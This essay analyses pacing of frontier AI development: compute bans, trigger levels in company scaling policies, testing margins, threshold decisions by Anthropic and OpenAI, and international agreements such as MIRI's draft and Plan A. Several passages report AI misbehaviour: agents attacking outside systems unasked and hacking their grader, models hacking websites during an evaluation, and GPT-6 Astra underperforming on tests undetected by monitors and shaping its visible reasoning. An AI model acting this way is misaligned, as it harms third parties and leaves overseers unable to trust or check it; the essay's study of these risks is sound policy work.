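The effect on a dangerous transition depends on where the danger begins. If the next run would have been dangerous, the ban postpones it by nearly the full year. If the danger starts at 20 times the current effective compute, the ban postpones it by three months. The table compares several policies for a case in which the dangerous stretch begins at five times the current level and ends at 20 times:

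| Policy | Months until it begins | Months until it ends | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 8.4 | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| One-year ban, sudden end | 12.0 | 18.6 | 6.6 |
| One-year ban, then a limit that rises until companies catch up two years later | 18.1 | 23.4 | 5.3 |
| No ban, but a limit that rises threefold a year | 17.6 | 32.7 | 15.1 |

Lifting the ban gradually removes the overnight jump and delays the end of the dangerous stretch by almost eight months instead of three. But it also makes that stretch shorter than it would have been with no restraint, because catching up within two years requires the limit to rise about 24-fold a year, faster than normal progress. Catching up always requires some part of the path to go faster than normal. Lifting the ban gradually spreads out the faster progress but doesn't keep it away from the dangerous levels.

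Only the slowly rising limit gives people more time within the dangerous stretch, because it stays in force throughout. felipecalerof argues against short pauses because the most useful time for preparation comes when AI is close to the dangerous level. A pause that ends before then may add nothing to that time, or even shorten it. A full stop could still be better if there were no good warning signs of danger, or if preparation took so long that no gentler slowdown would be enough.

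The slow limit also builds up less overhang than its length suggests, because each increase in the limit uses some of it up. After nearly three years, companies in the example could train a model with about six times the effective compute the limit allows, which is about the same gap as after a one-year ban. That gap would still allow a large jump if the limit disappeared overnight, and it would make the limit harder to enforce in the meantime. As the cost of reaching the limit falls, more companies can afford to break it, and each has more to gain by doing so.

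## Capability limits set in advance, and what the extra time is for

Slowing down has drawbacks for as long as it lasts, whether or not danger is near. A trigger level is a way to avoid slowing down too early. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, works at full speed while its models are well short of it, and adds safeguards or stops when a model gets close. The plan works only if the company can tell that a model is close while there is still time to act, and then does what it promised.

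### Testing with a margin

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the central idea as "if-then" commitments: if a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, then the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies.

A company needs a safety margin in its testing because detecting a capability only once it is dangerous is too late. Anthropic originally tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and a dangerous one. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold increase that triggered a new test, the next test should have come before any model reached the dangerous level.

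Anthropic did not keep these numbers for long. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that by October 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed buffer because it could not predict confidently how much more capable a model would become. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

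Smooth progress can also use up a margin if it is fast. If capability doubles every d months and tests come every m months, capability grows between tests by a factor of:

2^(m/d)

| Doubling time | Growth with tests every 3 months | Growth with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

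A sixfold margin lasts about 2.6 doublings, which is ten months if capability doubles every four months and two and a half months if it doubles every month. The margin also has to cover the time it takes to run the tests and act on the results.

During takeoff, d shrinks from one test to the next. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 13% less time, as in the earlier example with a returns ratio of 1.5. With a test every six months, capability grows 2.9-fold before the first test, 4.0-fold before the second, 6.8-fold before the third and 23-fold before the fourth. A sixfold margin is enough for the first year but too small for the next six months. The first two results would not have looked alarming, because growth stayed comfortably within the margin both times.

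Testing after a fixed amount of progress, instead of a fixed time, avoids this problem. Anthropic's fourfold rule did this, at least for progress captured by its measure of effective compute. But the tests then have to come more and more often. After two years in the example, a fourfold gain takes about seven weeks, and Anthropic had found even three months too short for careful testing. Some tests can't be sped up much. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, and says that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

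Trigger levels therefore work much better with pacing. A waiting period or a compute cap that keeps d at four months also keeps a six-month test useful. A company that plans to develop at full speed until it reaches the trigger level will have its least reliable tests when it most needs them.

The tests also have to be hard enough to show how capable a model is. If a model solves nearly everything in a test, the result doesn't show how much of the margin is left. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November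 the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Trigger levels for automated AI research

The main companies all have capability levels for AI that does AI research, but define them differently. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Level | What counts as reaching it | Planned response |
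|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |

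Google DeepMind has separate critical levels for automation and acceleration, and had reached neither by its own account in October.

Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an instruction to halt, and the level's speed criterion would trigger that instruction very late. The criterion is a fivefold speed-up sustained for "several months", and OpenAI's example is a generation of progress in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations before it could confirm that it had reached the level. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could provide an earlier warning if the company had a reliable test for one.

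Anthropic's level is easier to reach, but it is hard to tell when a company has reached it. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so even a careful outside measurement could not show whether the company had reached its own level.

In July, Anthropic also clarified that the level does not cover a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but growing difficulty cancels the gain, because progress might then continue at a steady pace. That is sensible for a measure of acceleration. But people could lose the ability to do or check the research themselves without any change in pace, and this part of the policy would not cover that.

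### When models reached the levels

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

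The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought after the autumn assessment that it had been crossed.

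On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

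Nine months passed between the admission that the threshold was hard to rule out and the decision that the company had met it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it grew almost fivefold in that time. On the other hand, a good early warning requires acting on a forecast, and Anthropic did so when it could have waited for clearer evidence. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

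Anthropic continued its research after meeting the threshold, and its policy did not require it to stop. Zinner reports that the company is "evaluating the implications", and its plan calls for more monitoring and security.

OpenAI's framework also calls for a halt when a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, the company decided it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Some training of Astra continued under the new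 controls.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after that decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and says that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Reaching that level led to real and expensive changes, but the company was also responding to an accident. In the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", its agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have done because of the test results alone.

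In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to reword the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold, he expects the company to act anyway. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He still wants them to honour thresholds that seem too strict, because companies in a hurry will always find reasons to exempt a particular case.

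### Promises to stop and the behaviour of competitors

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did, and not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

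Anthropic gave three reasons. Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous, so reaching a threshold had not persuaded others to act. Governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. A company acting alone could not meet some of the requirements for later levels, such as keeping a model safe from the most capable state hackers. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

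Arithmetic supports that last argument. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year, its nearest rival reaches the same level only three months later than the leader would have. The other nine months of the pause don't delay the first dangerous model any further, unless the rival depended on the leader's discoveries or responds by pausing too.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither seems likely to apply soon. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second situation would require them all to be unusually open about their safety work. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other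 cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If every company's restraint depends on what the others do, the rules give little protection unless somebody sets a common limit.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for developers to have to show, at each of a series of capability levels, that their safeguards are adequate before they go further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the levels should be or how a company would pass.

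Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects constant disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He thinks compute caps are more promising for now. A regulator can count chips without deciding how dangerous a model is, although a cap limits harmless progress as much as dangerous progress.

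### Driving in fog

All of this assumes that someone has set the trigger level correctly. The statistician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. He thinks the driver has to stop, whereas Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, given how short Anthropic's waiting period is.

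Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. With a reaction time of one second and good brakes, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. If the driver can see for 40 metres, slowing to 50 is enough, but slowing to 85 barely helps. Häggström's driver can hardly see a hand held up in front of his face, so no speed is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone, including developers, can tell how close AI is to a critical threshold. They would not wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything, because little time might remain by then. They write that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and then two days to go the rest of the way.

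People who favour advancing carefully can reply that smaller steps give more chances to notice danger and turn back. Suppose a model shows warning signs once it is within a factor of three of the dangerous level, and each test has a 60% chance of detecting them. If each new model is ten times as capable as the last, a company will test a model in that range only about half the time, so its chance of a warning is about 29%. If each model is instead 1.5 times as capable as the last, the company will test two or three models in the range, and the chance rises to about 91%.

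The calculation assumes that warning signs exist and that each test has an independent chance of finding them. If a model conceals its abilities, every test may fail for the same reason, so ten tests would be no better than one. If the danger appears without warning signs, small steps only limit how far past the threshold the company goes, which helps only if the danger grows gradually enough for the company to turn back.

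The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that some dangers can be seen in advance, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe showed behaviour that could cause one in a stronger system. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that tried to hack the system grading them and sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

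But developers don't always notice such signs. Mowshowitz recounts that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. The evidence comes largely from such deliberate tests, and overall the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

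Developers can predict AI capabilities better than Häggström suggests, but nobody has shown that they can predict dangerous ones early enough to stop. The step approach is most convincing when a company actually holds back between steps, as OpenAI did when it kept its largest training run on hold and studied smaller ones. Even then, the smaller runs would not reveal abilities that appear only at large scale.

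### Whether a later crossing would be safer

More time before a dangerous transition makes it safer only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Some of what safety researchers learn comes from longer study of the models they already have. The rest comes only when more capable models exist to study. If they learn u per year in the first way, and v in the second way from all the models on the path to the dangerous level, their total knowledge after t years, when AI reaches that level, is:

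u · t + v

A delay of D years adds u · D. It leaves v the same, because AI passes through the same levels, only later.

Suppose a safe crossing requires 10 units of knowledge, the dangerous level is two years away, u is 2 and v is 3. Researchers will have 7 units by then, and a delay of a year and a half would provide the rest. If a safe crossing requires 30 units, they need an extra eleven and a half years. If it requires 10 but u is only 0.2, they need an extra 33 years. Nobody can measure safety knowledge this way, but the main positions on delay correspond fairly well to different values of these quantities.

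Amodei thinks u has recently become large. He saw little point in the pause people called for in 2023, because models could not yet deceive or plan well enough to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two, used for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His view assumes that safety research can now advance quickly without more capable models, and that it is not very far behind.

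Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. They say many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and they would pause AI research as soon as possible. Their position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, since Lifland could accept that two years would help and Amodei does not say that two years would remove the risk.

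Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster whether AI surpasses people quickly or slowly. They must therefore assume that, for any delay a slowdown alone could bring, u · D in the formula stays far below what is needed.

There is little evidence on u. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the model before it, which is quick progress on one measure. But Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, which weakened an important method of checking on it. Amodei makes a strong case that delay is worth more now than in 2023, because researchers can now study deception and sabotage in real systems. His estimate that a year or two would make a great difference is much more speculative.

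The value of delay also depends on what a restraint slows. If a company loses half its chips, its safety researchers may lose half of theirs, and u falls. Anthropic's waiting period is better designed in this respect, because it keeps a new model out of capabilities research but lets safety researchers use it at once. Safety researchers then have better tools than capabilities researchers for two weeks. That is too short to matter much, but a waiting period of months would give safety work a real advantage.

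### The cost to people alive now

Anyone who argues for a delay of several years also has to count the people who would die waiting for cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. For the average person alive today, a one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half the deaths, the threshold would be less than 0.4 points.

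A delay that helped as much as Amodei hopes would easily meet this standard. If two years of safety research lowered the risk from 10% to 5%, each year would achieve more than three times what the standard requires. A long delay is harder to justify, because researchers would probably solve the easiest safety problems first. If the first year lowered the risk by three percentage points and each later year's reduction was 20% smaller than the one before, only the first seven years would be worthwhile.

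The average hides a conflict between generations. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%, so a delay that is clearly good for the 20-year-old could be clearly bad for the 80-year-old. Counting people not yet born would greatly strengthen the case for delay, since extinction would prevent them from ever living and a wait of a few years would affect them very little.

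The calculation also treats AI as likely to go well if it doesn't kill everyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what superintelligence would do, it would save no lives, and every year of delay would give everyone another year to live. Even on an optimistic view, delay sacrifices less than it first appears to, because pacing does not take away existing AI. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using today's models, and a cap on capabilities research would leave more chips for them to use.

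## Whether the transition can be prevented as well as postponed

A developer that holds back alone delays the first crossing of a dangerous threshold by at most its lead over its rivals, unless they rely on its models and ideas or follow its example.

People could prevent a dangerous transition either by never building superintelligence or by waiting to build it until they know how to stay in control. The main proposals for lasting restraint take the second approach. They would hold AI below the threshold for years or decades, which would require nearly every country to take part.

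### When one developer holds back

Suppose the leading developer could reach the dangerous level in 12 months at full speed, and its only rival is six months behind and moves equally fast. The table shows how many months pass before either developer reaches that level. An independent rival keeps its speed whatever the leader does, while a rival that relies on copying slows to half speed once it has caught up and has nothing left to copy.

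| What the leader does | Independent rival | Rival that relies on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 12 | 12 |
| Slows to two-thirds speed | 18 | 18 |
| Slows to half speed | 18 | 24 |
| Stops | 18 | 30 |

In every case, somebody still crosses the threshold, but the leader can delay the crossing. If the rival is independent, the leader can delay it by six months by slowing to two-thirds speed, and stopping altogether adds no further delay. If the rival relies on copying, the leader can delay it by 18 months by stopping.

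The leader's example might also persuade the rival to slow down. Amodei says companies become much more interested in a safety practice after a few recruits turn them down, citing Anthropic's use of it. This probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt, such as letting in outside evaluators, than for a pause that would make a company lose its lead. Rivals would also have to believe that the leader had slowed down, which is one reason Larsen and Dean want auditors to verify how companies use their computing power.

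### The American lead over China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

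Even if China caught up with a slower US, it would not necessarily go further. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own models) and worse algorithms and models to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

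Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for Forethought, argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, not its research lead of a few months. He estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability (roughly the square root of 3.5, or a λ of 0.5 in the growth law). The American laboratory could then match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own computing power.

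In the example above, an independent rival that worked 1.9 times as slowly would need 34 months to reach the dangerous level, so the leader could spread its 12 months of work over nearly three years before the rival overtook it.

The gap between American and Chinese companies does not seem to have widened, although it should have if American research were nearly twice as fast. Scher and colleagues put it at around six months, and Parrack still describes it as a few months in October 2026. Either the extra computing power is worth less than he thinks, or Chinese companies make up the difference by copying. If they copy, American pacing would slow them down, which strengthens his case.

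He also argues that pacing might not slow the US much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those setbacks. Slowing down would also give American laboratories time to protect their models and algorithms. If China can steal them, it can make up much of the American lead overnight.

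Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its computing power when the US couldn't, export controls on chips might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a strong case for taking pooling seriously. It argues that national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough chips to match the Americans. China seems to have enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, and possibly several times that many, though a single model could require millions by 2030.

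Pooling would reduce the American advantage but might not remove it. If the largest American laboratory had a quarter of American computing power, it would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, and by the same square-root rule its research would be 1.5 times as fast.

A failure of export controls could do more damage. Anthropic describes a 2028 scenario in which the US leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. The nine-to-one ratio is also uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to one. The gap may have grown since, or the two estimates may measure different things.

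Parrack's argument is good evidence that the US could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. But a country that intends to stay ahead will eventually cross the threshold itself unless it also gets others to stop.

### An agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an agreement that would stop AI development before any system could automate AI research. The US and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

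The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and too high a limit could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for purposes such as self-driving cars.

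To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity data and whistleblower reports, and inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about two years to complete 10^24 operations.

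The agreement would also ban research into better general-purpose AI. This sounds harder to enforce than a limit on chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

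If a country openly built superintelligence despite the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to stop it. That wording leaves room for force, which makes the agreement a more credible deterrent but also more dangerous if governments misjudge what a rival is doing.

The restrictions would last as long as the danger did, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting them:

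- safety researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to continue development

They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They prefer an agreement that can last a long time, which leaders could end early if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

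AI's recent progress has weakened the plan. Scher and colleagues designed it to control training, but they warn that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments must also control the use of existing models. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that AI may have already reached this point or is close to it. An agreement that didn't stop people from using today's best models for secret research would be considerably weaker than the one Scher and colleagues intended.

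### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents an alternative called Plan A as a scenario. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and Kokotajlo gives it only a 5–20% chance.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's four principles. Governments forbid rapid intelligence explosions, so that progress stays closer to its historical pace. Companies publish their frontier research, including how they train and align their models. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so nobody gets an overwhelming lead. The countries can undo much of the progress in hardware if the deal collapses.

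Two rival countries could each have the means to destroy the other's new chips, for example with kill switches. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control new chips, find existing ones and audit each other's data centres. Development would continue during most of the delay, with a pause in the mid-2030s when AI reached the level of top human experts. MIRI's agreement would stop development well before that level. Plan A would therefore give safety researchers more capable systems to study and use, but it would rely on governments to stop development much closer to the danger.

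Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports the group's view that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Plan A therefore aims for a safer transition after about a decade of delay. Larsen and Dean, who both worked on Plan A, expect a compute cap to provide a year of delay, which they say would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

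*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing use and threaten each other's chips, but has no actual procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because if American officials thought a model was safe and Chinese officials did not, being able to destroy each other's data centres would not settle the disagreement.

### Why a fixed computing limit erodes

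Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute becomes weaker over time, because better algorithms need less computing power to produce the same capability. If a dangerous system now needs m times as much as the limit allows, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit stops being enough after this many years:

ln(m)/ln(g)

With a threefold fall each year, a margin of 100 lasts 4.2 years.

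| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 13 years | 25 years | 51 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from research published in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also used it in 2026, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold a year, at which a margin of 100 would last only two years.

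A ban on large training runs might slow the fall. At the 1.5-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small models, the same margin would last 11 years. But AI systems that are good at research might find improvements faster than people have.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. At the threefold rate, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in about four years. The largest permitted unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to one in two and a half years.

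This is their main reason for restricting research. A margin of 100 would last 30 years only if the computing power needed fell by a factor of no more than about 1.17 a year. A single large breakthrough could also use up years of margin at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

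Plan A has a similar problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2029 to 2040, they would end up about 177,000 times as efficient. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might also cap sales or have manufacturers redesign chips so that people couldn't train AI on them.

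In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers who could publish freely would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to limit access to such research to people with security clearance. Others replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, and that the American and Chinese governments could each secretly run a dangerous algorithm once both had it. Open publication makes it easier to check whether the governments are keeping to the agreement, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce against everyone else.

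Another participant proposed letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would leave fewer chips for a sudden race if the agreement failed. It would also give up more of AI's economic benefits than Plan A, which lets computing power grow.

### If an agreement breaks down

A failed agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Scher and colleagues expect their restrictions to face secret government projects and countries that refuse to join. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first. It could start quickly because chips would still exist under their plan. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but would also end many harmless uses of AI.

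Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after the collapse of Plan A would be much faster and more dangerous than one that started now, because companies would have built up so much computing power and a stock of published but forbidden algorithms. Destroying the new chips would reduce the computing power, but nobody could withdraw algorithms that had been public for years.

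How much a deal's fragility matters depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose that risk is 10%, and a deal would lower it to 2% if it held but raise it to 30% if it broke down. The deal reduces the overall risk only if it has more than about a 71% chance of holding. If the risk is instead 90% without a deal, 10% if the deal holds and 95% if it breaks down, a 6% chance of holding is enough. Two people could therefore agree on how likely Plan A is to break down and still disagree about whether to try it.

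### The case against stopping

Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American pause that China does not join, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries, unless China could cheat undetected. He wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His other two reasons apply even to a perfectly enforced agreement. If safety research needs only a year or two, a ban lasting decades would give up a great deal for little extra safety.

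Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end America's technological lead, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and monitor chips. But they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison is plausible if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the new powers would be a real and immediate drawback, while the concentration of power they were meant to prevent would be much more speculative.

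Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to stop AI progress and then resume it from a worse position. A pause by one country fits that description well, because rivals keep improving and the country may restart with less time to be careful. The objection is weaker for a worldwide pause that gives safety researchers time to make progress. Even then, the world might restart from a worse position if unused chips and algorithms had built up.

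Leicht prefers to keep the ability to slow AI down when necessary. He suggests combining limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how fast capabilities may rise. He argues that this could suit even people who want rapid progress, because it might prevent the drastic crackdown that would follow if AI got out of control. But a speed limit that always lets AI advance only postpones the threshold. Preventing a dangerous crossing also requires a rule that developers stop when they cannot show that the next step is safe.

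### Where governments stood in late 2026

Catastrophic AI risk had become a subject for heads of state by September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top agenda item for the coming meeting between President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. During Xi's state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it would not limit what either may build.

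The American government still opposed slowing AI down. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules. She contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

On September 29, Trump brought technology leaders together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it leaves companies to police themselves and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

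Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China despite progress at the summit. Neither MIRI's agreement nor Plan A could work without both the United States and China, so on this evidence lasting prevention was a long way off.

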